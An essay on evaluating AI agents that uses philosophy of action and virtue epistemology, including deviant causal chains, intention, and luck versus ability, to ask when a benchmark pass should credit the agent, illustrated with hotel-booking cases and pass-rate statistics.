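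In Flynt's more dramatic example of a judge's failure, an agent said that a certain page in a company's records didn't exist, without having opened the page. Two leading language models rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85, and GroundEval gave it 0.000. But the two models saw only the question and the answer, so the example shows that a judge needs the trajectory, not that a judge would fail with it. The answer was also false, so an ordinary answer key would have caught it too.

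Reading the trajectory takes many language model calls, however. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the Universal Verifier makes about 65 calls, mostly to decide which criteria each screenshot is relevant to. A benchmark with 1,000 such runs would need about 65,000 calls, and more if the designer repeats the scoring to reduce chance variation.

Running checks that take little compute first can reduce the number of runs a language model has to judge. In CXBench, the final-state check rejects 258 of the 840 runs and the software rules reject another 137, so a language model would need to judge only the remaining 445, a little over half. But the designer would then have no assessment from the judge of the failed runs, including any in which something like a login wall stopped an agent that had worked well.

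## When has an outcome been brought about intentionally?

A process grader can fail an agent for breaking a rule, but the agents in hotel cases 4 and 6 may have kept every rule. In case 4, the agent asks a clerk to add the quiet-room note, and the clerk adds it. In case 6, the agent's faulty tool call raises an alert, and a clerk who investigates adds the note. Under both the but-for test and Halpern's definition of causation, the two agents get the same credit. Most people would credit only the first, because the second, though it wanted the note and caused it, didn't bring it about intentionally. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about what "intentionally" adds to wanting an outcome and causing it.

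### The causal theory of action

The most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action, which holds that an action is intentional because of the mental states that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* credits the modern version to Donald Davidson. In his account, a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, makes sense of the action and causes it. Suppose Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut, but he also wants a cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but only the haircut is his reason. Davidson explains this by saying that only the desire for a haircut caused him to go. In later versions, the desire and belief usually cause an intention, which then causes the movement.

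An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who flips a switch also turns on the light and may, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Davidson treats these as three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two. Similarly, the agent in case 6 intentionally makes a tool call but doesn't intentionally alert the staff.

The trouble for the theory is that a desire can cause exactly what the person wanted by a route that makes it an accident. Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain, and they keep returning to the same few examples:

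- **The climber.** A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that he could loosen his hold, and the thought unnerves him so much that he does loosen it, without ever choosing to.
- **The nephew.** A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this version of a case by Roderick Chisholm.
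- **The pigs.** A man shoots at his victim and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

In all these cases, the person's beliefs and desires cause the death or the fall that he wanted, but he doesn't bring it about intentionally. In response, Davidson required that the attitudes cause the action "in the right way", but he despaired of saying what the right way is.

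### Did the chain go wrong before the act or after it?

The gunman fires the gun intentionally, and the causal chain goes wrong afterwards. The climber does nothing intentionally, because the chain goes wrong between his thought and the movement of his hands. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil uses the philosopher John Bishop's terms, calling the climber's case basic deviance and the gunman's non-basic deviance. The nephew is harder to place. Keil groups him with the gunman because he is at least driving intentionally, but in the version above his nerves take over, as the climber's do.

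Whether the chain runs inside or outside the body matters less. Keil cites an example by the philosopher Stoecker in which a man injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He does it so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted, so this is the same kind of case as the pig example.

Case 6 belongs there as well. The agent's act is the tool call, which it makes to add the note. The causal chain goes wrong after that act, when the call fails and sets off the alert.

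The climber's problem could also arise with an AI agent. Suppose the model writes in its working notes that it might add the quiet-room note once the guest has confirmed the dates, and the code that connects the model to its tools mistakes this sentence for a tool call. The note is added to the booking because the model was considering it, but the model hadn't yet decided to add it.

In another earlier example, an agent tried to edit a different guest's booking, mistyped the reference and added the note to the correct booking. The final state matched the designer's goal but not the agent's, so this isn't a deviant chain of either kind.

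### Can anyone say what "the right way" is?

#### Following the plan

A natural fix for causal chains that go wrong after the act is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a version of this requirement to Alfred Mele and Paul Moser. The gunman's plan involved no pigs and the agent's plan in case 6 involved no alert, so by this standard neither brought the result about intentionally. The agent in case 4 did, because the clerk was part of its plan.

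Keil objects that hardly anything happens exactly as planned. Suppose the agent asks one clerk for the note, and a colleague at the next desk overhears and adds it. The agent didn't plan that either, but few people would call the result an accident. Saying that the alert contradicts the plan and the colleague doesn't won't distinguish the cases, because the plan covers neither. Keil compares plans to novels. If Flaubert doesn't say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it, and the gunman's plan likewise specifies nothing about pigs.

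A grader can still use the plan as evidence, especially since language models often write their plans down. But someone has to decide which departures from the plan matter, and the written plan may leave out some of what led the model to act.

#### No gaps, and continuous guidance

To rule out causal chains that go wrong before the act, Myles Brand required that the intention cause the movement directly, with nothing in between. This excludes the climber, whose nervousness comes between his thought and the movement of his hands. Keil thinks it also excludes many ordinary actions, because there is normally some gap between deciding and moving. The requirement would be unworkable for software agents, because parsing code, a network and a server all lie between a model's output and the change in the database.

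Other philosophers look at what happens during the act. Harry Frankfurt held that an agent has to guide an action as it happens, which the climber doesn't do. John Searle similarly required the intention to remain effective throughout. Keil replies that this approach can't cover the consequences of an act, because a bullet flies too fast for anyone to guide it, even when it hits its target in the normal way.

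The notion of guidance also creates a problem for Davidson's followers, who want to explain control in terms of causes and so can't assume it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that philosophers should give up the causal theory and define action by control. A grader that can measure control can use it as a criterion without choosing a side, because grading doesn't require reducing action to anything simpler.

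#### Sensitivity to what the agent intended

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop propose a more measurable condition. They require the behaviour to be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, it would have behaved correspondingly differently. The climber fails this test because his grip would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed that a safety latch attached the rope to his hips.

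A designer could test this condition with a replay. The earlier replays removed the agent's action to see whether the note disappeared. This one would keep the guest's request the same and change a detail in the agent's action, such as "away from the elevators" to "on a low floor", to see whether the note on the booking changes too.

| Case | Does the note change with the agent's wording? |
|---|---|
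| 1. The agent writes the note | Yes |
| 2. The note was there from the start | No |
| 3. A clerk writes it unprompted | No |
| 4. A clerk writes it because the agent asked | Yes |
| 5. The agent writes it, but a clerk would have done so otherwise | Yes |
| 6. The agent's faulty call raises an alert, and a clerk adds the note | No |

In case 6, the clerk finds out what the guest wanted and writes that, regardless of what the faulty call contained. The table's answers match most people's judgements about who deserves credit in all six cases. The but-for test, the last-writer rule and Halpern's definition each differ from those judgements in at least one case.

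The replay's result, however, depends on how the clerk works. In case 4, a careful clerk might check the guest's original message and ignore the changed wording, so the agent would lose deserved credit. In case 6, the alert might display the text of the failed call, and the clerk might copy it. The note would then change with the agent's wording, even though the agent had no idea that a clerk would see it. The test also passes the agent whose working notes were mistaken for a tool call, since changing the notes would change the edit. Finally, the test needs a detail that the designer can vary, and a flight is either cancelled or not, so the designer could only change which flight the agent names.

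#### Limiting luck

Mele and Moser also limit how much an intentional success may depend on luck. This rules out the case of the pigs, since the gunman could repeat his shot many times without causing another stampede. The limit is harder to draw in less extreme cases. Suppose an agent finds the right field in only one of 20 attempts. When it does find the field, it still seems to add the note intentionally, because it was lucky only in finding the field and then wrote the note as it meant to. The designer therefore also has to ask which part of the success depended on luck.

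Davidson thought that no repair could be complete. Conditions strict enough to exclude every deviant chain would amount to a law that an intentional action of a certain kind follows whenever they hold, and he believed that no strict laws link mental states to behaviour. Designers do not need a complete repair, because their rule only has to cover the routes that their own environment allows, and they can add to it when a new kind of accident turns up.

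### When the chain runs through another person

The clerk acts intentionally in both case 4 and case 6. Bishop used the term "heteromesial" for chains that run from one person's intention to the matching behaviour through a second person's intentional action.

In Peacocke's example, the best known, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from the brain and stimulates the patient's nerves so that the body does exactly what the patient intends. The movements are perfectly sensitive to the intentions, so if the patient had intended to raise the other arm, the neurophysiologist would have made that arm go up. Yet the movements don't seem to be the patient's own actions, because the neurophysiologist decides each time whether the body will move. An outcome can therefore be sensitive to a person's intentions without that person having brought it about intentionally.

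Peacocke's remedy was to exclude every causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. According to *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025), Brand also took all such chains to undermine agency, whereas Bishop allowed some. In Bishop's example, an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant acts intentionally throughout, but the patient is still the one who moves the arm.

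Bishop explained the difference by feedback. When people move an arm, signals about its position return to the brain and let them correct the movement. With the assistant, these signals reach the patient. With the neurophysiologist, they don't. Bishop therefore proposed that a simple bodily action is intentional if and only if:

1. the person has an intention to do it;
2. the intention causes the matching behaviour;
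3. the behaviour is sensitive to the intention; and
4. feedback, if there is any, goes back to that person if it goes to anyone.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this doesn't work. If the neurophysiologist had a second link that passed the signals on to the patient, the patient would receive the feedback, but the neurophysiologist would still control the movements. Bishop can't easily object to the extra link, since he already accepts that a second person can carry signals in the other direction.

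Buckareff argues that a device would undermine the first person's agency just as a second person would, if it intervened in the process to carry out its designer's intentions. This matters for AI agents because so much software stands between the model and the environment. Suppose a program repairs malformed tool calls before they reach the booking system. If it only adds a missing bracket, it is like the assistant who holds the wires. If the model leaves out the booking reference and the program works out which guest was meant, the program has made part of the decision. It has also suppressed the error message that would have revealed the mistake to the model. The program's contribution matters to someone who wants to credit the model, but not to someone who counts the program as part of the agent.

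In case 4, the agent completes an action of its own by asking the clerk for help, and the clerk then responds with another action. The patient in the neurophysiologist's case doesn't complete even a simple action without the second person. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* separates the two situations for this reason, so Peacocke's ban on chains through other people's intentions, which was meant for bodily movements, needn't exclude case 4.

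But the note must still be attributable to the agent, as well as the request. Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that people can be fully responsible for what somebody else freely does if they intentionally create the conditions for it in a way that causes it. Blomberg is concerned with moral blame, but the same idea distinguishes the two booking cases. The clerk in case 4 acted because of a request that the agent made intentionally, while the clerk in case 6 acted because of an alert that the agent raised by accident. The clerk's contribution and freedom to do otherwise can be the same in both cases.

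### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 account starts from what people know about their own actions. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. If we ask him why, he says he is operating a pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water, and after further questions he says he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer gives a description under which his action is intentional. If he had said he wasn't aware he was pumping water, he wouldn't have been pumping it intentionally.

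If we asked the agent in case 6 why it was alerting the staff, its honest answer would have to be that it didn't know it was. The agent in case 4 can explain what it is doing and why: it is messaging the clerk to get the note added.

Anscombe held that people know their own intentional actions without observing them. An observer may have to look at a board to know what someone is writing on it, but the writer doesn't. Anscombe also thought that this knowledge sets the standard for the action. If an agent says it is adding a note to booking 12 and then edits booking 21, the mistake is in the edit, whereas the same statement from an observer would itself be mistaken. This is a reason to withhold some credit from the agent that reached the correct booking through a typing error, because its action was wrong by its own description even though the final state was right.

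The argument from "Why?" is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that "I didn't realise" usually expresses a complete lack of awareness, so at most the argument shows that people can't be wholly unaware of what they do intentionally. Also, anyone who hears "Why are you pumping water?" learns from the question itself that they are pumping water.

That second problem is worse when the subject is a language model. If an evaluator asks a model why it added the note, the question reveals that the note is there, and the model can supply a plausible reason. The model can also reread the trajectory, but then its answer rests on observation, as anyone else's would. What the agent said before it acted is better evidence because there was no result yet to explain. Knowing what one is doing is also different from being able to tell that one has finished, which is what the experiments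 in simulated houses tested. People can know that they are posting a letter without knowing whether it will arrive.

### Two formal accounts

Malle and Knobe (2001) report a common view among philosophers that people can want almost anything but can intend only their own actions or what those actions directly control. For example, a fan can want an athlete to win, but can intend only to do something that brings about the win.

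#### Goals and intentions

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made a similar distinction in a logic that they hoped could help specify artificial agents. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate and revise it. An agent $x$ has a persistent goal $p$ if

- $x$ believes that $p$ is false now,
- $x$ has chosen that $p$ will be true later, and
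- $x$ will keep to this choice until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

The definition places no condition on who makes $p$ true. If the agent's persistent goal is that the note be on the booking, the clerk fulfils it in cases 3, 4 and 6, just as the agent does in case 1. In case 2, the agent has no such goal once it has read the booking, because it then believes the note is there.

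An intention is a persistent goal about the agent's own doing. The simplest version by Creel and colleagues is

$$\text{WEAK-INTEND}(x, p) = \text{P-GOAL}\bigl(x,\; \exists a\; \text{DONE}(x,\, a;\, p?)\bigr),$$

where P-GOAL stands for a persistent goal, and the part in the inner brackets means that $x$ has just done some action $a$ and $p$ is true at the end of it. The idea is that a clerk who writes the note unprompted fulfils the agent's goal but not its intention.

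The formula doesn't quite achieve this, because it requires $p$ to be true when the agent's action ends but doesn't require the action to have made it true. In case 3, the clerk writes the note while the agent is looking up the booking. When the lookup ends, the agent has just done something and the note is there, so the formula counts the intention as fulfilled.

Cohen and Levesque's original definition is stricter. Just before acting, the agent must believe that it is about to do something after which $p$ will be true, and it must not have ruled out that $p$ will be true after this particular action. The lookup fails this condition if the agent expected to have to write the note afterwards. But if the agent sees the clerk's note and sends a thank-you message, it correctly believes that the note will be there when the message ends, so the message fulfils the intention. In case 4, the definition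 would likewise count a thank-you message and not the request, because the note isn't there yet when the request ends. To use either definition for credit, a designer would have to add one of the causal tests.

The logician Singh found a related problem in the original theory. It implies that an agent's persistent goal will eventually come true, even if the agent does nothing, as long as the agent is never wrong when it believes the goal has been achieved and never comes to think it impossible. Creel and colleagues respond by assuming that agents don't procrastinate forever, so an agent with a persistent goal eventually adopts a plan it believes will work. This makes the agent act, but the formula still doesn't require the result to depend on what the agent does.

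#### Seeing to it that

The logic of "seeing to it that", which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and John Horty helped to develop, leaves beliefs and goals out altogether. It treats time as a tree. Several futures are open at any moment, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. Let $H$ be the set of futures that are open at the moment of choice, and let $K$ be the ones that remain after the choice. The agent sees to it that $p$ if

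$$p \text{ holds in every future in } K, \quad\text{and}\quad p \text{ fails in at least one future in } H.$$

The first condition requires the choice to guarantee the outcome, and the second requires that the outcome wasn't already settled. The table applies both to the bookings. Unless otherwise indicated, the entries assume that the agent's write tool always works, that nobody deletes a note, and that clerks are free to add a note or not.

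| Case | Does the agent's choice guarantee the note? | Could the note have been missing? | Does the agent see to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent writes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. It was there from the start | Yes | No | No |
| 3. A clerk writes it unprompted | No | Yes | No |
| 4. A clerk writes it on request | No | Yes | No |
| 5. A clerk would have written it otherwise | Yes | Only if the clerk might have missed the booking | Only in that event |
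| 6. An alert leads a clerk to write it | No | Yes | No |

In case 5, the but-for test depends on what the clerk would have done, whereas this logic depends on what the clerk could have done. Under this logic, the agent saw to it that the note was there if there was any chance a diligent clerk would be called away before reaching the booking.

Case 4 shows the drawback of requiring a guarantee. Because the clerk is free to refuse, the agent does not count as seeing to it that the note is added, however sensible the request. On a strict reading, even case 1 would not qualify if the write tool failed once in a thousand calls.

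The logic also treats refusals differently than a comparison with a no-action baseline does. If an airline agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket but doesn't, and nobody else can cancel it, the agent sees to it that the ticket stays, because there was a possible future in which it was cancelled. An agent that carefully checks the fare rules therefore gets credit, but so does one that never replies, since it also leaves the ticket alone.

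The logic rejects case 6, but it doesn't test for intention. The agent that mistyped a booking reference made an edit that guaranteed the correct note, and without that edit the note could have been missing. So, in the logic's sense, the agent saw to it that the note was there, even though it was trying to do something else.

### Do language-model agents have intentions?

Some researchers avoid the question. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to AI systems because these words encourage people to think of the systems as human. They also cite Pacchiardi and colleagues, who defined lying by language models without mentioning intent because the term has no clear definition for such models.

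Ward and colleagues' first informal definition is that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action at least as good for the agent. Suppose an agent values the quiet-room note at 10 points and the effort of writing it subtracts 1 point. Writing the note is then worth 9 points and doing nothing is worth 0. If we guarantee that the note will appear anyway, doing nothing is worth 10, so the agent intended the note. Writing the note also updates the booking's "last edited" field. If we guarantee only that update, doing nothing is still worth 0, which is less than 9, so the update was a side effect.

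In general, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and let $\hat\pi$ be an alternative. Let $U$ be the agent's utility and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\bigl[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\bigr].$$

$Y$ must also contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise it could include the "last edited" field alongside the note, since guaranteeing both would make doing nothing as good as writing. Sets are necessary because an agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that an agent isn't counted as intending outcomes that chance would have produced anyway.

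The definition builds on one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best that could happen under its policy. Ward and colleagues object with the example of an app that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the app but one it can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the app intends the viewing only when the user is asleep, when the opposite seems right. Case 3 is the hotel equivalent, because the clerk's unprompted note saves the agent the work.

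Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intend an outcome that it believes will happen whatever it does. In case 5, an agent certain that the clerk would add the note by evening couldn't write it intending there to be a note by evening, though it could intend the note to be there sooner. An agent that didn't know about the clerk could intend either.

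#### Testing for intentions from the outside

Nobody can read a language model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome in advance changes what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

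They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. A second agent had trained with coins in many places. When the coin was in front of it, it no longer headed for the end of the level, so it had intended to get the coin. Both agents would have passed a final-state check if the coin had been at the far end.

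They also applied the definition to short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin. Because the advice changed once help was certain, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to him.

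Another conversation shows how the method can go wrong when an evaluator wants to change one fact about the world but also changes the wording of the request. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. It is more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

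Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition also applies to very simple systems. A thermostat turns the heating off if something else warms the room, so by this definition it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. They say the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system fits the model of a rational agent, and they argue that GPT-4 fits it approximately. Someone who shares Shanahan's doubts can accept all these test results without calling what they measure an intention.

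#### What a grader can use

A designer can run the behavioural test on a booking by starting the run with the note already in place. Changing the booking is better than changing the prompt, given what happened with the C-4 request. If the agent finds the note and leaves it alone, that is evidence that it writes notes in order to get them onto bookings. A replayed script, like the one D'Oro and colleagues used, would add the note again. If the agent also adds it again, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have written without first looking at the field and might have stopped had it looked.

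This test can't distinguish case 4 from case 6. Both agents would stop if the note were already there, because both were trying to get it added, just as the gunman was trying to kill the man whom the pigs trampled. Ward and colleagues say they define the intention with which an agent acts, which is different from whether it did something intentionally. To separate the two cases, the grader also has to check how the note came to be added, either by changing the agent's wording in a replay or by comparing what happened with the agent's stated plan.

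Most graders can do without either check. In a closed environment where a failed call only returns an error, no clerk or alert can turn a mistake into a success. The checks become worthwhile when a failure can trigger help, for example from staff who investigate alerts or software that fills in missing values. Even then, a designer could vary the tasks and run more of them instead of asking what the agent intended. An agent that edits the right booking because of a typo will usually edit a wrong one the next time, which will lower its score.

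## When does a success show ability rather than luck?

An evaluator who leaves intentions aside can still ask whether a pass came from an ability that would produce more passes. Most of the philosophical work on this question comes from the study of knowledge, because a belief can also be true by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives an example of what philosophers call a Gettier case. Mary sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be dozing in another chair, out of her sight. Mary's belief is true and she had good reason for it, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

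### The archer and the two gusts

Ernest Sosa assesses beliefs as one might assess a shot at a target. A shot is accurate if it hits, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) identifies a basic kind of knowledge with apt belief, belief that is true because the believer is competent.

In Sosa's terms, a shot can be accurate and adroit (skilful) without being apt (accurate because it was skilful). Suppose a skilled archer aims well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another blows it back. The arrow hits the target, but Sosa attributes the hit to luck.

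The same thing can happen to a hotel booking. Suppose the agent adds the quiet-room note at 2:00. At 3:00, a faulty import from another system blanks the field. At 4:00, an engineer repairing something else restores the bookings from a 2:30 backup, which brings back the note. The agent did its work well and the final state is right, but the agent did nothing to restore the note.

Most of the earlier tests don't identify this run as lucky. The agent is a but-for cause, since the backup would have held an empty field without the agent's write, so it is also a cause under Halpern's definition. The note also depends on the agent's wording, because the backup would have preserved whatever the agent wrote. Only the last-writer rule denies the agent credit, and it would do so even if the restore were a planned part of every import.

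According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Greco holds that a person succeeds because of an ability if the ability is an important and necessary part of the causes and nothing else matters more in explaining the success. Strange events tend to become the main explanation. Anyone who saw the arrow's flight would explain the hit by the gusts, much as they would explain a success in a deviant causal chain by the strange event in it.

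In *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, Greene objects that a strange event can be part of a skilful success. A poker player reads her opponent well and calls his bet with a 95% chance of winning. The next card is the king of spades, the one card that hurts her. Only an ace can save her now, and the last card is an ace. Greene argues that she still won through skill, because her 95% chance already included the cases where an ace saves her.

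Greene then changes the archery case to match. The archer shoots through a tunnel with two fans, one on each side, and knows that each has a 10% chance of switching on. Shooting straight gives her an 82% chance of hitting the target, because it works if neither fan blows (81%) or if both blow and cancel out (1%). If both fans blow and the arrow hits, Greene credits her skill, because she chose her shot with that possibility in mind. Her skill would not get credit if a dog carried the arrow to the target, because that has nothing to do with archery.

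By Greene's standard, an agent would deserve credit for the surviving note if it had read the maintenance schedule and knew that a restore follows each import, but would have been lucky if it knew of neither the schedule nor the restore. That seems right, and a grader could look for evidence of this knowledge in what the agent read and wrote before it acted.

The archer whose arrow is blown off course by one gust and back by another is still a good archer. Her hit isn't evidence for or against her skill, and if only the first gust had blown, she would have missed through no fault of her own. A benchmark designer who finds a run like this in the log should rerun it instead of changing the pass to a fail.

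### The visitor who asks the way

Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, argues that people often don't deserve credit for what they know. They would deserve it if knowledge were success through ability. In her example, Morris arrives at Chicago's train station and asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by has lived in the city all her life and tells him it is two blocks east. Morris believes her and now knows where the tower is, but he is right because of her ability rather than his own.

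Lackey turns this into a dilemma by comparing Morris with Fiona, who sees a barn from her car and correctly believes that it is one. Unknown to Fiona, it is the only real barn in an area full of barn façades, so many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn. Yet Fiona's eyesight explains her true belief far better than anything Morris did explains his. Any standard of credit must therefore either deny credit to Morris or give it to Fiona.

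Several philosophers reply that credit can be shared. Greco says another person's outstanding performance doesn't cancel the credit you deserve for yours, as long as your own abilities are appropriately involved. Wayne Riggs points out that hardly anyone accomplishes anything entirely alone. Sosa compares Morris to a quarterback who gets partial credit for a touchdown pass that a teammate has to catch. In *Virtue epistemology*, Greco (2021) later describes some knowledge from testimony as a joint achievement of the people who cooperate.

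Lackey accepts that people can share credit, for example when two birdwatchers identify an eagle together. But she thinks Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to the opposing team but has no idea whether his receiver is well placed. She also argues that partial credit is too easy to get. In her example, Isabella works for three days on a mathematical proof. One night her roommate secretly removes a negation sign, and the next night adds one elsewhere. The two changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She surely deserves part of the credit, but she was also lucky, so deserving partial credit doesn't show that someone succeeded without luck.

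Isabella's proof is much like the booking that the import blanked and the engineer restored. If a grader gave the agent half a point for the booking run, nobody could tell whether the half point meant luck or shared work.

Agents are often in Morris's position too, because a customer or colleague gives them the answer. Unlike a philosopher, a designer can decide which ability the task is meant to test. Morris's success is some evidence that visitors can find their way by asking, though not that they know Chicago. Finding the way by asking still takes a little judgement. Lackey requires that Morris would have rejected directions from someone obviously drunk, or from someone who told him that the tower was in France. A designer can test for similar judgement by having a simulated colleague give the agent a booking reference for the wrong hotel and checking whether the agent rejects it.

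### Luck in the surroundings

Duncan Pritchard explains the difference between the two gusts and the barns by distinguishing two kinds of luck. Intervening luck comes between the ability and the success, as the gusts do. Environmental luck concerns the conditions in which the ability operates. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) illustrates environmental luck with an archer who picks one of several targets and hits it. Unknown to him, force fields around all the other targets would have repelled his arrow. He could easily have failed, but nothing interfered with the shot he took, so the hit is still his achievement.

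Suppose an agent searches for a hotel's cancellation policy and finds ten pages, nine of them out of date. It opens one at random, happens to get the current one, and applies the policy correctly. By the reasoning about the force fields, the agent deserves credit for this run. But if it always picks at random, it will apply the wrong policy in nine out of ten similar cases. An agent can therefore deserve credit for a success that doesn't show ability, even when nothing interferes with the run.

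Greco's reply to the barn case helps here. He argues that abilities are relative to an environment. Tiger Woods can sink putts in good weather but not in a hurricane, and a driver surrounded by façades can't reliably recognise barns there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ability similarly, as success across a range of situations like the ones a person typically faces. For an agent, we can write this as

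$$\text{ability} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim D}\bigl[P(\text{pass} \mid \sigma)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ is a situation and $D$ describes how often the agent will meet each one. If real hotels leave old policies online, $D$ should include them, and the agent that picks at random has little ability. If they don't, its habit is harmless.

Some dangers don't belong in $D$. Greco, reviewing Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations* under the same title, repeats Sosa's example of a fielder who makes a superb catch under lights that could easily have failed. The fielder gets full credit, and so should an agent that succeeds even though its server nearly crashed.

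The choice of $D$ can greatly change a score. In Microsoft's tests on ThinkingBox, GPT-5.2 passed 70.20% of attempts at retail tasks and 22.40% at auto-insurance tasks. Its average of 46.28% is a poor estimate of its pass rate on either kind of task.

Achievement may require more than success through ability, since raising one's arm is a success due to ability but hardly an achievement. Gwen Bradford's account therefore requires an achievement to be difficult as well as competently caused. *Achievements, Luck and Value* instead requires either a high level of skill or a significant obstacle, so an easy putt by Woods still counts, as does raising an arm after a car accident. A hotel wants an agent that adds a simple note every time, whether or not that is an achievement. Difficulty matters to a benchmark mainly because a task that every agent passes can't be used to tell which agent is better.

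### What 20 attempts can show

A benchmark usually aims to measure ability, and a single pass is weak evidence of it. If an agent passes all of $n$ independent attempts at a task, the lowest pass rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on an agent's success rate is 5% after one pass in one attempt, 55% after five out of five, and only 86% even after 20 out of 20.

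Microsoft ran each model 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 models, passed 65.36% of attempts. It passed at least once on 91.12% of the tasks and all 20 times on 25.25%. The table compares it with two models whose averages are almost equal. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of a model's passes that came from tasks it never failed.

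| Model | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed every time | Passes from tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% | 36% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% | 8% |

A single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 has roughly a one-in-three chance of being on a task that it passed every time. For Kimi-K2.6, the chance is about one in twelve. Kimi-K2.6 can solve more of the tasks at least once than Claude Opus 4.6, but it is much less likely to repeat a success.

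GPT-5.4 failed all 20 attempts on 45 tasks and passed all 20 on 128. On the remaining 334, it passed about 61% of attempts. If its chance of passing had been the average, 65.36%, on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only about one task in 5,000. The average must therefore combine tasks that it completes very reliably with others that it rarely completes.

Neither passing at least once in 20 attempts nor passing all 20 is quite the same as ability. The first measure is generous, because an agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would meet it about 64% of the time. The second is harsh, because an agent with a 95% chance on each attempt would meet it only about 36% of the time. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that would make success at least highly likely in normal conditions, which suggests looking at the pass rate on each task. How high that rate has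 to be depends on the work. A programmer who can test every attempt may need only one good result in 20, but a hotel that sends each change straight to its booking system needs a higher pass rate.

The 20 attempts also start from the same records, so they differ mainly through randomness in the agent and in the model that plays the customer. A replayed script, like the one D'Oro and colleagues used, would probably leave the right records all 20 times. Repetition measures how consistently an agent succeeds in one situation. The designer has to change the records and requests to learn how widely it succeeds in others.

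### The helper who always steps in

Repeated attempts are even more misleading when someone else can finish the work. Suppose a clerk reviews every booking in the evening and adds any missing notes. An agent that never writes a note will pass every time, whether it makes 20 attempts or 1,000. More attempts only make us more certain of how well the agent and the clerk do together.

Let $p$ be the agent's own success rate, and let $h$ be the share of its failures that the clerk repairs. The pass rate is then

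$$p + (1 - p)h.$$

If the clerk repairs every failure ($h = 1$), the success rate is 100% whatever the agent's ability. If the clerk repairs 90% of failures, an agent that succeeds alone 30% of the time scores 93%, and one that succeeds alone 80% of the time scores 98%, so a 50-point difference in ability becomes a five-point difference in score. With a clerk who repairs only 10% of failures, the same agents score 37% and 82%, and without a clerk they score 30% and 80%.

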